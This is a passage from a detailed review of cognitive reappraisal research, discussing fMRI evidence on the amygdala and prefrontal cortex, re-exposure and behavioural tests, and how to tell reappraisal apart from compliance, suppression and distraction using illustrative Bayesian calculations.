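A Bayes factor of 10 means that the data are ten times as likely if there is an effect as if there isn't. A factor of 1/10 means the reverse, and a factor near 1 is inconclusive. Bo and colleagues could then define each system by its pattern across the conditions. The last column uses invented signals to illustrate each pattern, in the order neutral, unpleasant, reappraised.

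| System | G | R | Where it mainly lies | Example signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reappraisal only | No effect | Rise | Anterior prefrontal cortex, at the very front | 1.0, 1.0, 1.5 |
| Both | Rise | Rise | Frontal and parietal cortex, insula | 1.0, 1.4, 1.8 |
| Emotion, unaffected by reappraisal | Rise | No effect | Amygdala, hypothalamus and other deep regions | 1.0, 1.4, 1.4 |
| Emotion, reduced by reappraisal | Rise | Fall | Cortex towards the back of the brain | 1.0, 1.4, 1.1 |

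All four systems appeared in both samples. This replication matters because the signal recorded while people look at unpleasant pictures is added when calculating G and subtracted when calculating R. If chance raised a voxel's signal in that condition, G would rise and R would fall, and the voxel would appear to belong to the system that reappraisal reduces. Chance is unlikely to do this to the same voxels in a second group of people.

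Contrary to the early model, the amygdala responded to unpleasant pictures about as strongly when people reappraised them as when they did not. Bo concluded that "it's really the cortex that is responsible for generating people's emotional responses." That goes beyond the data, because the amygdala may help start an emotion that reappraisal then changes elsewhere in the brain.

Gaze direction could explain the drop in activity at the back of the brain, where much of the cortex processes vision. An earlier study by van Reekum and colleagues (2007) found that where people looked accounted for part of the difference in brain activity between regulating emotion and just viewing.

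"Reappraisal only" also means selective only among these three conditions. Bo and colleagues did not test people while they distracted themselves or did a hard task unrelated to emotion. According to Dartmouth, the anterior prefrontal regions are important for abstract thought and for picturing the distant future. They might therefore be active when someone plans a holiday, as well as when a participant imagines an injured man's recovery.

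It isn't certain that all the participants used reappraisal. Jiang, He and colleagues (2026) reused the scans of these 358 people in *Common and distinct neurofunctional signatures of dynamic naturalistic emotion regulation strategies* and described the participants as having used acceptance or reappraisal. Acceptance means noticing an emotion without judging it or trying to control it. If many participants did that, a brain system that looks specific to reappraisal may also be involved in other ways of dealing with an emotion.

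### Whether the amygdala responds less

The largest test is *Emotion regulation capacity lacks a shared neural signature* (Sicorello, Zaehringer and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered analysis in which a consortium of 32 research teams pooled 40 fMRI datasets with 2,175 healthy participants. In the four largest studies, with 730 people, unpleasant pictures raised amygdala activity by 0.16 standard deviations, and reappraisal changed it by 0.01. The Bayes factor for reappraisal was 0.03, so the data were about 33 times as likely if reappraisal had no effect.

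This result is not fully independent of Bo's. Two of the four studies, with 356 people, come from the Pittsburgh group that supplied Bo's scans, and their sample sizes match Bo's almost exactly, so about half of the 730 people were probably also in Bo's study.

The 2014 meta-analysis found a consistent reduction, and several things could explain the conflict. Small studies that examine the amygdala specifically are easier to publish when they find a reduction. Timing may matter too. Pierce and colleagues (2022) found that reappraisal lowered amygdala activity only late in the trial. That makes sense, since people need time to find another interpretation. If activity fell by 0.3 units in the last quarter of a trial and not at all before then, the average over the whole trial would fall by only 0.075. (These figures are invented.)

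The type of material people view may also make a difference. Jiang and colleagues showed video clips to 59 people and cued them to react naturally, accept their feelings or reappraise. Amygdala activity was lower during reappraisal, possibly because a clip gives people longer to reinterpret what they are seeing.

Unchanged amygdala activity wouldn't prove that reappraisal had failed, though. Like the late positive potential, the amygdala responds to pleasant and otherwise important things as well as to threats. Sicorello and colleagues suggest that reappraisal may change whether an emotion is pleasant without making the event less important to the person.

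### Who is good at reappraising

The consortium mainly studied how people differ in reappraisal. Researchers estimate how well someone reappraises from a questionnaire, usually the Emotion Regulation Questionnaire, and from how much reappraising lowers the person's ratings of bad feeling and their amygdala activity. These three measures barely correlate across people, which suggests that they don't all reflect one capacity.

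| Pair of measures | Correlation | 95% confidence interval | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in ratings and drop in amygdala activity | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.15 | 1,377 |
| Drop in ratings and questionnaire | 0.05 | 0.00 to 0.10 | 1,397 |
| Drop in amygdala activity and questionnaire | 0.01 | −0.05 to 0.06 | 1,833 |

Only the correlation between ratings and amygdala activity was statistically reliable. It was 0.08, which means the two measures share less than 1 per cent of their variance. A single study would need more than 1,000 participants to have a good chance of detecting a correlation that small, and the typical earlier study of these individual differences had about 25.

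Most of the questionnaires measure habit, not ability. Three of the studies, with 444 people, also asked how able people thought they were at reappraisal, but those answers didn't predict the drop in ratings either. People who thought themselves more able showed slightly smaller drops in amygdala activity (a correlation of −0.12).

None of the three measures was related in the expected way to activity in the prefrontal and other control regions. Among 1,958 people, the correlation between the drop in ratings and average activity in those regions was between −0.03 and 0.03. Chance and the search for strong correlations could explain the contrast with the earlier analysis of 30 people. When the true correlation is zero, about 5% of samples of 30 people will still show a correlation above 0.36 or below −0.36, and researchers who search thousands of voxels for the strongest correlation will find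 larger values. Bo and colleagues also reported that their systems varied with people's success at reappraising, but the consortium's analysis largely includes the samples they used.

Larger drops in people's ratings were associated with slightly less activity in regions involved in movement and sensation. This pattern was clear only after the consortium left out one large dataset, collected around the first COVID-19 outbreak.

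The consortium also found that people whose amygdala signal rose more during reappraisal had larger rises nearly everywhere else, including the two control networks (correlations of 0.29 and 0.24). If control regions acted as a brake on the amygdala, people with the largest prefrontal increases should instead have the largest drops in the amygdala. Some people have bigger fMRI signals throughout the brain, perhaps because of their blood vessels, and this hides what a particular region contributes.

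Unreliable scores probably explain some of the missing agreement as well. A person's drop in amygdala activity is the difference between two noisy averages, and noise weakens correlations:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other).

If the true correlation between feeling better and reduced amygdala activity were 0.3, and each measure had a reliability of 0.3 (an invented figure), researchers would observe a correlation of 0.09. So a modest link could exist even when studies find almost none. But clinicians could not use scores this unreliable to tell which of two patients is better at reappraising.

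### When measures move together within a person

Disagreement between people says little about whether the measures move together within one person. Suppose that three people reappraise, with these invented results:

| Person | Drop in amygdala activity | Drop in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Carl | 0.1 | 1.5 |

Amygdala activity and the rating fall in all three people. But Ana has the largest drop in amygdala activity and the smallest drop in her rating, so the correlation between the two drops across people is negative. Sicorello and colleagues give a real example of how a pattern across people can differ from the pattern within one person. People who often reappraise tend to be happier than others, but a given person probably reappraises most on bad days.

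Within a person, brain activity does vary with feeling. Sicorello and colleagues cite studies in which patterns across the whole brain tracked people's ratings from one picture to the next, with large effects, while amygdala activity tracked them more weakly. The consortium also analysed responses to single unpleasant pictures in two of its large samples, and found that differences between people accounted for only 7 to 8 per cent of the variation in ratings, but about 60 per cent of the variation in amygdala and control-region activity. The picture task is poorly suited to ranking people because it was designed to make almost everyone feel worse when looking at a wound than at a chair, and it does.

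### What else produces the same pattern

Like reappraisal, mental arithmetic can raise prefrontal activity while lowering amygdala activity and bad feeling. In an experiment by van Dillen and colleagues (2009), people saw an unpleasant picture and then did a sum, without being asked to see the picture differently. Harder sums, which put more load on working memory, lowered the amygdala's response and people's reports of bad feeling, and raised activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex.

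McRae and colleagues (2010) compared reappraisal with distraction. Participants looked at unpleasant pictures while either reappraising them or holding a string of letters in memory. Amygdala activity fell in both conditions, but it fell further with the letter task. Reappraisal produced more activity in medial prefrontal and anterior temporal regions that help to process emotional meaning. Anyone using only the larger drop in amygdala activity to identify reappraisal would therefore have picked the letter task.

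Reappraisal and suppression look different in brain scans. Goldin and colleagues (2008) showed disgusting 15-second films to 17 women. When the women reappraised, prefrontal activity rose in the first few seconds and the amygdala responded less. When they hid their reactions, prefrontal activity rose towards the end and the amygdala responded more. This fits Gross's claim that reappraisal acts early and suppression late, but 17 people are too few to rely on, especially since larger studies have cast doubt on the amygdala result.

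In the study by Jiang and colleagues, acceptance and reappraisal both engaged midline brain regions that are active when people think about themselves. Acceptance involved more activity in the amygdala and in regions that support movement and sensation, while reappraisal involved more activity in frontal and parietal control regions. Acceptance also reduced negative feelings less, so some of the difference in brain activity may reflect how much better people felt rather than which strategy they used.

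A more serious difficulty is that a placebo can activate a brain region associated with reappraisal. Petrovic and colleagues (2005) gave volunteers a harmless saline solution that they believed was the anti-anxiety drug they had received earlier. The volunteers found unpleasant pictures less unpleasant, and activity rose in their lateral orbitofrontal cortex, a prefrontal region just above the eyes. In *Distinct Contributions of the Dorsolateral Prefrontal and Orbitofrontal Cortex during Emotion Regulation*, 58 people reappraised both unpleasant and neutral pictures, and the same region was active only when the pictures were unpleasant. This suggested that its activity was a marker of reappraising an emotion. But if expecting relief is enough to activate the region, a participant could show this activity just by trusting the instruction to work, without thinking of a new interpretation.

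### From an active region to a mental process

Seeing activity in a control region and concluding that someone reappraised is an example of reverse inference, which means working backwards from brain activity to a mental process. The likelihood ratio matters here just as it does for a lower rating. Suppose that a region is active in 90 per cent of people who reappraise and 70 per cent of people who distract themselves, and that before the scan we thought the two equally likely. Then

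P(reappraised | active) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7) ≈ 0.56.

The scan has raised our estimate from 50 to 56 per cent. A better scanner wouldn't help much, because the region is involved in so many things.

The control regions active during reappraisal also serve other purposes. Silvers (2015) lists working memory, choosing and holding back responses, and self-monitoring among their functions. In the study of 58 people, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was active when participants reappraised either unpleasant or neutral pictures, so its activity doesn't depend on having a bad feeling to reduce. *Neural Basis of Anticipatory Anxiety Reappraisals* reports that distraction, suppression and mindfulness also engage this region.

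He and colleagues scanned 34 people who either reappraised their own bad memories or thought of what they would say to help a stranger reappraise one. A computer program could not distinguish the two tasks from the pattern of activity in the control regions, even though a person thinking of how to comfort someone else may not be regulating her own emotion.

The consortium's results cast doubt on whether these regions are specific to regulation. In the four largest studies, control-region activity rose by 0.22 standard deviations when people simply looked at unpleasant pictures, and by a further 0.37 when they reappraised them. Without one outlying study, the increases were 0.18 and 0.08, and the evidence that reappraisal raised activity at all became inconclusive. The overlap between viewing and reappraisal is compatible with both Barrett's and Gross's views of emotion.

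Patterns of activity across the whole brain might be more specific to reappraisal than activity in any single region. Jiang and colleagues trained a program to tell from a whole-brain scan whether people were reappraising a clip or reacting naturally. It was right for 83 per cent of the people in the original sample, each tested with a version trained on the others, for 88 per cent of 33 new people, and for 81 per cent of the 358 people who had seen photographs. Using any single region or network was less accurate than using the whole brain.

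The consortium then tried this decoder on its four largest studies. People scored 0.30 standard deviations higher when they reappraised unpleasant pictures than when they just looked at them. But they scored even higher when they looked at neutral pictures, 0.41 standard deviations above the same baseline. The decoder may therefore partly detect the absence of bad feeling, which successful reappraisal, distraction and neutral pictures have in common.

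A second decoder, which other researchers had trained to measure bad feeling, erred in the opposite direction. Its score rose by 0.69 when people looked at unpleasant pictures and by another 0.15 when they reappraised, as though reappraisal had made them feel worse. It may also pick up mental effort. Researchers could train a better decoder by including people who are distracting themselves, suppressing or doing sums, so that it learns to distinguish reappraisal from these tasks as well as from looking.

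### Stimulating the prefrontal cortex

Brain scans show which regions are active during reappraisal, but they don't show whether a person needs those regions to reappraise. To test this, researchers can alter a region's activity and see whether people reappraise better or worse. They do this by sending magnetic pulses through the skull or passing a weak electric current between electrodes on the scalp.

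Feeser and colleagues (2014) applied an electrical current over the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex in a study of 42 people. Compared with a sham treatment, the current lowered arousal in people who were trying to feel less and raised it in people who were trying to feel more. It seems to have helped people follow their instructions, as one would expect of a general control region, and can't simply have calmed everyone.

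An experiment by Zhao and colleagues (2021) comes closer to separating reappraisal from distraction. They gave magnetic stimulation to 90 people, 30 at the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, 30 at the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex and 30 at the top of the head for comparison. Everyone then used both strategies while viewing pictures of people being left out. Participants' ratings and brain waves both showed that stimulating either prefrontal region improved regulation, but that the dorsolateral region mattered more for distraction and the ventrolateral region more for reappraisal.

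A demand effect is unlikely to have produced that result. Participants might guess that the stimulation should help them, but few would know which part of the prefrontal cortex should help with which strategy. A general improvement in performance from stimulation would also be a poor explanation. With 30 people in each group, the size of the difference is uncertain, and the specialization was only relative.

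None of this shows that the ventrolateral region works by reducing activity in the amygdala. The magnetic pulses directly reach only the outer brain, and their effects spread along connections to other regions. Sicorello and colleagues note that stimulating different sites can produce similar clinical benefits, and suggest that the treatment may reorganize a wide network instead of repairing one weak part. To test whether the ventrolateral region acts as a brake on the amygdala or changes what the picture means to the person, researchers would have to stimulate the region and then scan people as they reappraise. If the brake explanation is right, activity in the amygdala should fall further even when the temporal lobe represents the picture as it did before.

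## Whether the change lasts and guides behaviour

Suppose the woman who imagined a wedding and the woman who counted bricks return after half an hour. The experimenter shows them the church photograph again and asks them only to look. If reappraisal changed what the picture means to the first woman, it should still upset her less than if she had never reappraised it. The brick counter never gave the picture another meaning, so she should see a funeral again once she stops counting.

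In a re-exposure test, participants regulate their response to a picture or memory, then encounter it again later with no instruction to regulate. A lower response the second time is hard to attribute to distraction or to the effort of following an instruction, because the researchers no longer ask for either.

### Habituation and memory

People react less to almost anything they have seen before. According to Mastria, Ferrari and Codispoti (2017), in *Emotional Picture Perception*, the late positive potential (LPP) shrinks when the same picture is repeated. Researchers therefore need other unpleasant pictures that participants saw just as often but only watched. Let V be the response to a new picture, H the part that repetition removes and L the part that an earlier reappraisal removes:

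Previously watched: V − H

Previously reappraised: V − H − L

The lasting effect of reappraisal is the difference between people's later responses to pictures they reappraised and to pictures they saw equally often without reappraising, because habituation affects both sets. Comparing the reappraised pictures with new ones would measure habituation and reappraisal together, so the difference could be large even if reappraisal had no lasting effect.

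But people may not habituate equally to reappraised and viewed pictures, even when both are shown equally often. In *It's all connected!*, participants later recognized 97 per cent of the pictures they had reappraised and 93 per cent of those they had only viewed. *Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Affective and Semantic Valence Among Women* reports that recognizing a picture can itself enlarge the LPP. Better memory for reappraised pictures might therefore hide a lasting reduction in the LPP.

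Participants may also remember the instruction and follow it again. If a woman sees the church picture and thinks "oh yes, the wedding", she is reappraising it a second time. A new meaning that comes back unprompted is a success for someone who wants to feel better next week, but a researcher who finds a lower response can't conclude that the picture itself had become less upsetting to her.

### Half an hour later

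In *Previously reappraised*, MacNamara, Ochsner and Hajcak (2011) gave participants the new meanings, as Foti and Hajcak had done. Participants read a negative or a neutral description before each picture, then saw the same pictures half an hour later without descriptions. Unpleasant pictures that had come with a neutral description produced a smaller LPP than those that had come with a negative one. As with the 1964 soundtracks, though, it is unclear whether the neutral descriptions calmed people or the negative ones made them more upset.

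In *Weathering the storm of emotions* (Zehtner, Neudert and colleagues, 2023), 57 people had to find their own reappraisals. They saw each picture six times, always with the same instruction, and rated their negative feelings from 1 to 7 after each showing. Half an hour later they saw the pictures again, without warning or instructions.

| Pictures and first instruction | Average rating during regulation | Average rating half an hour later |
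|---|---|---|
| Neutral, look | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Unpleasant, look | 4.74 | 4.42 |
| Unpleasant, reinterpret | 2.72 | 3.81 |
| Unpleasant, distance | 3.07 | 3.90 |

When participants saw the pictures again, about 30 per cent of the relief from each tactic remained. During regulation, the late positive potential (LPP), a brain response that is larger for emotional pictures, had been smaller, but the reduction was reliable only for reinterpretation and only in the later part of the wave. On re-exposure, the LPP no longer differed between pictures participants had reappraised and those they had only watched.

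Zehtner and colleagues suggest that six showings had already weakened the response to the watched pictures, leaving little for reappraisal to reduce. Their averages don't fit this well, because there was still a response to reduce. In the later part of the wave, the response to watched unpleasant pictures exceeded the response to neutral ones by 0.94 microvolts during regulation and by 1.35 half an hour later. A study of this size could have missed a small lasting effect, but probably not a large one.

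The lower ratings are also open to doubt, because someone who has given a picture a 2 six times may do so again to be consistent. Some participants also reported using their tactic again without being told to. Among those who remembered the instruction, this was much more common for reinterpretation than for distancing. If repeating the tactic had kept the ratings down, the reinterpreted pictures should have been rated clearly lower than the distanced ones. The difference was only 0.09 points and not reliable, so renewed reappraisal is probably not the main explanation.

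Earlier studies with the same delay had different results. Zehtner and colleagues report that Thiruchselvam and colleagues (2011) found a smaller LPP for reappraised pictures. According to *Regulating the blink*, the ratings in that experiment showed no lasting effect, the reverse of the 2023 result. Qi and colleagues (2017) found a smaller LPP after distancing but not after reinterpretation.

Thiruchselvam and colleagues also tested distraction. When people saw the pictures again, the LPP was larger for those they had distracted themselves from than for those they had simply watched, perhaps because distraction had kept them from getting used to the pictures. Hermann, Kress and Stark (2016), in *Neural correlates of immediate and prolonged effects of cognitive reappraisal and distraction*, showed people the pictures again a day later. According to the summary in *Should we keep some distance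 from distancing?* (Diers, Dörfel and colleagues, 2021), people still felt better about pictures they had reinterpreted, but not about those they had distracted themselves from. Both results fit the prediction that the brick counter's relief should end when she stops counting.

Personal memories would be a more realistic test than photographs of strangers. The review *Controlling unwanted memories* describes a study by Holland and Kensinger in which people reappraised their own bad memories to feel either less or more emotion about them. Half an hour later, they still rated the memories they had tried to feel less about as less intense than the others. This comparison can't show whether the first group of memories had become milder or the second more painful.

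### The amygdala up to a week later

*Getting Over It* (Denny, Inhoff and colleagues, 2015) tested whether repeating a reappraisal makes its effect last. Participants reappraised some unpleasant pictures once and others four times, and a week later they viewed them passively in a scanner. The amygdala responded less to pictures they had reappraised four times than to new pictures or pictures they had reappraised once. It also responded less to them than to pictures participants had seen equally often without reappraising, so habituation alone can't explain the result.

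Prefrontal activity was no higher for the repeatedly reappraised pictures, which is some evidence that participants weren't working to reappraise them again. According to a supplement to the paper, participants who had reappraised more successfully also had a larger lasting drop in activity in part of the right amygdala.

Other groups have looked for a lasting effect on the amygdala after delays of ten minutes to a week. Walter and colleagues (2009) tested distancing, Erk and colleagues (2010) compared healthy people with depressed patients, and Hermann and colleagues (2021) compared reinterpretation with distancing. Diers and colleagues (2021) tested distancing with 46 people, then with 47 new people in *Short- and long-term effects of emotion up- and down-regulation* (Diers, Gärtner and colleagues, 2023). In each study, 30 people took part in the test a week later.

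| Study | Delay | Amygdala response to pictures reappraised earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Walter and colleagues (2009) | 10 minutes | Lower |
| Erk and colleagues (2010) | 15 minutes | Lower in healthy people, not in depressed patients |
| Hermann and colleagues (2016) | 1 day | No lasting effect |
| Denny and colleagues (2015) | 1 week | Lower after four reappraisals than after one |
| Hermann and colleagues (2021) | 1 week | Higher after reinterpretation, no lasting effect of distancing |
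| Diers and colleagues (2021) | 10 minutes and 1 week | Higher |
| Diers and colleagues (2023) | 10 minutes and 1 week | No reliable effect, apart from a weak one in the right amygdala at 1 week |

The number of repetitions may explain some of the disagreement. Participants in both experiments by Diers and colleagues distanced themselves from each picture only once, so the lack of a lasting drop fits what Denny's group found for single reappraisals. But repetition doesn't explain why Walter's group found a drop with a very similar procedure, or why the response was higher in the 2021 study. After a week, that difference was clear only in the right amygdala, and it wasn't clear when the researchers analysed unpleasant pictures separately.

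The null result at ten minutes in the 2023 study is weak evidence against a lasting effect. The amygdala didn't respond reliably more to unpleasant pictures than to neutral ones at that point, so there was hardly any emotional response for an earlier reappraisal to have reduced. A week later it did respond more to the unpleasant pictures, but with 30 participants the study could detect only fairly large effects.

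A higher amygdala response need not mean that people felt worse. In Hermann's 2021 study, reinterpreted pictures produced more amygdala activity after a week but less negative feeling. The amygdala also responds to pleasant things, so a participant who remembered the happy ending she had invented might show more activity because the picture now interested her. Diers and colleagues took no ratings when participants saw the pictures again, so it is unknown whether this happened in their study.

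### Rebound

Walter's group also reported that amygdala activity rose just after people stopped distancing themselves and the picture disappeared. This resembles the way people who try not to think of something later think of it more. If the rise reflected returning emotion, reappraisal might postpone distress instead of preventing it.

Diers and colleagues looked for this rebound in 2021 by leaving a blank screen for 16 to 24 seconds after each picture. While the picture was visible, the amygdala was less active when people distanced themselves than when they let their emotions come. Afterwards, it was more active if they had been distancing themselves. But this rebound was reliable only when the researchers modelled the amygdala's response as lasting for the whole period, whereas in the 2023 study it depended on modelling the response as brief. Because the two results depend on different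 models, the rebound needs to be tested with a model chosen beforehand.

Scheffel, Diers and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive emotion regulation and personality*, found only a marginal rebound in the amygdala among 76 people, and its size was unrelated to how often they reappraised in daily life. The participants came from the same two samples, so this isn't a third independent test.

The 2021 rebound also followed neutral pictures. Photographs of everyday scenes gave participants little emotion to hold back, so returning distress is an unlikely cause. They may have been reacting to the end of a demanding task.

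### Choices

A person who has really changed how she sees something should also act differently, including in ways the experimenter never mentioned. Sokol-Hessner and colleagues (2009) tested this with money, in *Thinking like a trader selectively reduces individuals' loss aversion*. Loss aversion means giving losses more weight than equal gains. Suppose that someone can accept or refuse a coin toss that wins her $12 or costs her $8. A simple model of its value to her is

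½ × 12 − ½ × λ × 8,

where λ is the weight she gives to losses. If λ is 2, the toss is worth −2 to her and she refuses. If λ is 1.2, it is worth 1.2 and she accepts. By offering many gambles with different amounts, researchers can estimate λ from her choices without asking how she feels.

On some trials, participants treated each gamble as the only one they would face. On others, they thought like a trader and treated it as one of many in a portfolio. They were less loss averse when they thought like traders. The extra arousal they showed to losses over gains, measured by skin conductance, was also smaller, mainly because they reacted less to losses.

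The instruction to "think like a trader" may have suggested accepting more gambles, although nobody told participants to do so. It could also have changed their choices by prompting them to consider the odds across many gambles. If a coin toss wins $12 or loses $8, someone who takes it 100 times has only about a 2 per cent chance of losing money overall. She could sensibly accept each toss on that basis while hating losses as much as ever, and her choices would still give a lower λ. The skin conductance result suggests that participants' feelings changed as well, but not that this change affected their choices.

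Van 't Wout, Chang and Sanfey (2010) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If she rejects it, neither gets anything. People who reappraised accepted unfair offers more often than those who suppressed their emotions or did not regulate them. Reappraisal also affected how much they later offered to people who had treated them unfairly. These results help distinguish reappraisal from suppression, because a person who only hides her anger still has a reason to punish the other player.

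Shortly before the Palestinians applied for United Nations membership, Halperin and colleagues (2013) taught a group of Israelis to reappraise. A week after the training, they supported conciliatory policies towards Palestinians more than a control group did, and the difference was still there five months later. The participants had practised reappraisal on something other than those policies, so they had not simply rehearsed their answers. But supporting a policy in a questionnaire requires no sacrifice, and some participants may have guessed what the training was for.

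### When the situation could be changed

The review *Cognitive strategies to regulate emotions* calls reappraisal highly adaptive, partly because Gross and John found that habitual reappraisal correlates with well-being. But in the experiment by Zehtner and colleagues, habitual reappraisal didn't predict how much relief people got, either immediately or half an hour later.

Even if reappraisal reliably makes people feel better, that isn't always good for them. An applicant rejected for lacking a certificate might be disappointed enough to go back to college and earn it. If he decides instead that the certificate doesn't matter, he may feel fine and never get it.

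Researchers who study coping with stress have long held that no strategy is good in every situation. Troy, Willroth and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological Resilience*, give the example of problem-focused coping, in which people try to change the situation. People who use it when they have relatively little control over the adversity report more psychological symptoms than people who use it when they have more control. Reappraisal might instead help most when people cannot change the situation.

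Troy, Shallcross and Mauss (2013) tested this with 170 people who had recently been through a stressful event. They measured ability rather than habit, by asking participants to reappraise sad film clips in the laboratory. Participants who were better at reappraising were less depressed if their stress was uncontrollable, but more depressed if it was controllable. A general tendency for happier people to do well at the task wouldn't explain both results. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to reappraise their troubles, so the study doesn't show that reappraisal kept people from solving problems they could have solved.

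Haines and colleagues (2016) followed 74 people in daily life. Those with higher well-being reappraised more in situations they saw as less controllable, and less in situations they thought they could control. Matching the strategy to the situation could be good for people, or people who are doing well may find it easier to do so.

Troy and colleagues (2017) used socioeconomic status as an indirect measure of control, since people with less money usually have less control over their surroundings. Across three studies with 429 people, better reappraisers were less depressed, but only among people of low status. The studies therefore replicated the benefit under low control but not the harm under high control.

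Ford and Troy describe findings on racial oppression that suggest the opposite. Oppression is hard for any one person to control, yet frequent attempts to reappraise it were associated with more depression. This may be because ability and effort have different effects, so that being good at reappraisal could help in a situation where repeatedly trying and failing does harm. If so, controllability alone wouldn't predict who benefits.

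The best evidence of how reappraisal might do harm comes from research on politics. Ford and colleagues (2019) studied people who had voted for Hillary Clinton in the 2016 American presidential election. Those who reappraised the result more successfully felt less bad about it and took less political action, such as volunteering or protesting. In an experiment, a brief reappraisal lowered negative emotion, and people who felt less negative were less inclined to act. The link between emotion and willingness to act is still a correlation, but it would be expected if distress had been motivating people to seek change.

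## Which measurements identify reappraisal

The Clinton voters who reappraised the election most successfully also took less political action, which suggests that more had changed than their self-reports. A voter who only said she felt better would have had no obvious reason to skip a protest. But a voter who had stopped following the news might also have skipped it, so the drop in action is evidence against a demand effect but not against distraction.

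None of the measurements used in reappraisal research can confirm on its own that a participant is reappraising. *Distinct Contributions of the Dorsolateral Prefrontal and Orbitofrontal Cortex during Emotion Regulation* points out that the picture task gives researchers no way to confirm which strategy a participant is using at a given moment. Researchers can, however, ask which other processes would have produced the same result. The four main alternatives are compliance (giving the answers the experimenter seems to want), suppression, distraction, and the general mental effort that any hard task requires.

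### What each process predicts

The table compares someone using each process with someone who just looks at an unpleasant picture. Entries with a question mark are inferred from how the process works and have no experimental support.

| Measurement | Reappraisal | Compliance | Suppression | Distraction | Mental effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported feeling | Less bad | Less bad | Little change | Less bad | Often less bad |
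| Facial expression | Frown relaxes | Relaxes if she thinks of it? | Relaxes further | Frown relaxes? | Frown deepens |
| Appraisals | Shift | Shift where the wanted answer is obvious? | Little shift? | Little shift? | Little shift? |
| Involuntary responses | Weaker blink, often a smaller LPP | No change? | Colder fingers, smaller LPP | Smaller LPP, weaker blink? | Smaller LPP |
| Re-exposure | Some relief remains | Same answer if she remembers it? | No relief? | Relief mostly gone | Relief gone? |
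| Choices nobody mentioned | Fit the new meaning | No change unless she guesses the aim? | Less change than after reappraisal | No change once she stops? | No consistent change? |

No single measurement in the table distinguishes reappraisal from all four alternatives, and how to interpret some measurements depends on the alternative. For example, a relaxed brow is evidence for reappraisal over just looking, but suppression relaxes the brow even more, so a slightly tenser brow is evidence for reappraisal over suppression.

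Burr, Pizzie and Kraemer (2021), in *Anxiety, not regulation tendency, predicts how individuals regulate in the laboratory*, found this second pattern. They recorded skin conductance and facial muscle activity while 52 students looked at unpleasant pictures naturally, reappraised them or suppressed their expressions by keeping a neutral face. Less frowning and higher skin conductance were weak signs of suppression. If a student is equally likely to be reappraising or suppressing, the study's coefficients, taken at face value, imply that frowning-muscle activity one standard deviation above her usual level raises the probability of reappraisal from 50 to 56 per cent. If her skin conductance is also one standard deviation below its usual level, the probability rises to 59 per cent.

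Burr and colleagues then used these measurements to infer what students did when they could respond as they liked. Anxious students' readings resembled their own readings during suppression, while less anxious students' readings were closer to their readings during reappraisal. However, each comparison used only three averages per condition, and sets of three numbers often correlate strongly by chance. The study also had no distraction condition, so it couldn't show whether students who seemed to be reappraising were instead thinking about something unrelated.

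The late positive potential (LPP) does not help identify reappraisal. In *Impact of emotion regulation on emotional experiences following social rejection*, only distraction reliably reduced its early part. Mental effort also reduces the LPP. Sambuco and colleagues cite experiments in which holding information in memory shrank it, although nobody had asked participants to regulate an emotion.

Ratings are the measurement most open to demand effects, in which participants report what they think researchers expect. In *The dynamics of pain reappraisal*, people who used reappraisal to make pain feel worse rated it as more intense and more unpleasant, although the brain's response rose in only one region. The paper suggests a demand effect as an explanation and cites studies in which people were less likely to report a change when researchers hid the goal of regulating emotion.

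Researchers can hide the study's goal so that participants' expectations are less likely to shape their ratings. They can also compare the ratings with people's predictions. *In (visual) search for a new distraction* collected such predictions from participants who only imagined using each strategy. A match doesn't settle whether the ratings reflect expectations or real effects, because people may know from experience what works.

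### Why specificity matters

Some invented numbers show how much a second measurement can add. Suppose that a participant is equally likely to be reappraising or complying. She will give a lower rating with probability 0.9 if she is reappraising and 0.8 if she is complying. Once she has given one, the probability that she is reappraising is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.53.

Now add an involuntary measure, such as a weaker startle blink, which has a probability of 0.6 under reappraisal and 0.2 under compliance. It misses four reappraisers in ten, so it is a less sensitive test than the rating. But if she shows both changes, the probability becomes

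(0.9 × 0.6) / (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 0.77.

If her rating falls and her blink doesn't change, it drops to 0.36.

We can multiply the probabilities only if the two results are independent once we know what she is doing. Among people who are reappraising, those with lower ratings must be no more likely than the rest to blink weakly, and the same must hold among people who are complying. Pairs of bodily measures often fail this condition. Looking away from a wound, for example, probably affects both the blink and the LPP. If we treated a smaller LPP as independent evidence and gave it the same probabilities as the blink, our estimate would rise from 0.77 to 0.91. But if the LPP shrank exactly when the blink did, it would add no information, and the estimate should stay at 0.77.

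The calculation also leaves out distraction, which could weaken the blink as much as reappraisal does. The next table adds it and starts with all three explanations equally likely. The last column gives the probability of reappraisal after each result. The numbers are again invented, and the results are again treated as independent.

| Result | If reappraising | If complying | If distracted | Probability of reappraisal so far |
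|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower rating | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| Weaker blink | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.44 |
| Relief when she sees the picture again | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.73 |

The re-exposure test misses half of the people who reappraised, but it adds most to the final estimate because distracted people seldom pass it.

### Five criteria that need no human body

Criteria for reappraisal should therefore include at least one that each rival would probably fail. Researchers can apply the following five to anything that evaluates situations and responds to them, because none involves faces, sweat or brains.

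1. The appraisal shifts, and the shift predicts the change in response that comes later.
2. Evaluation and expression can be separated. Reappraisal changes both, while an instruction to hide a reaction changes only the expression.
3. The change appears in responses that nobody asked to have altered.
4. The change persists when the same situation comes up again without instructions.
5. The change is larger than the one after a matched control, which is a task that takes as much effort and hints as strongly at the wanted result but leaves the meaning of the situation alone.

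The separation between evaluation and expression has the strongest support in people, from both Gross's amputation film experiment and the pooled experiments. The separation is incomplete because suppression sometimes relieves bad feelings a little.

There is good evidence that regulating emotion changes responses that participants weren't asked to change, but less evidence that reappraisal in particular does. The startle blink is too fast to adjust on purpose, but participants in the startle experiments could choose their own strategy, which may not have been reappraisal. Participants in the money games were asked to reappraise, or to do something close to it, but "think like a trader" may have worked simply as advice on how to play.

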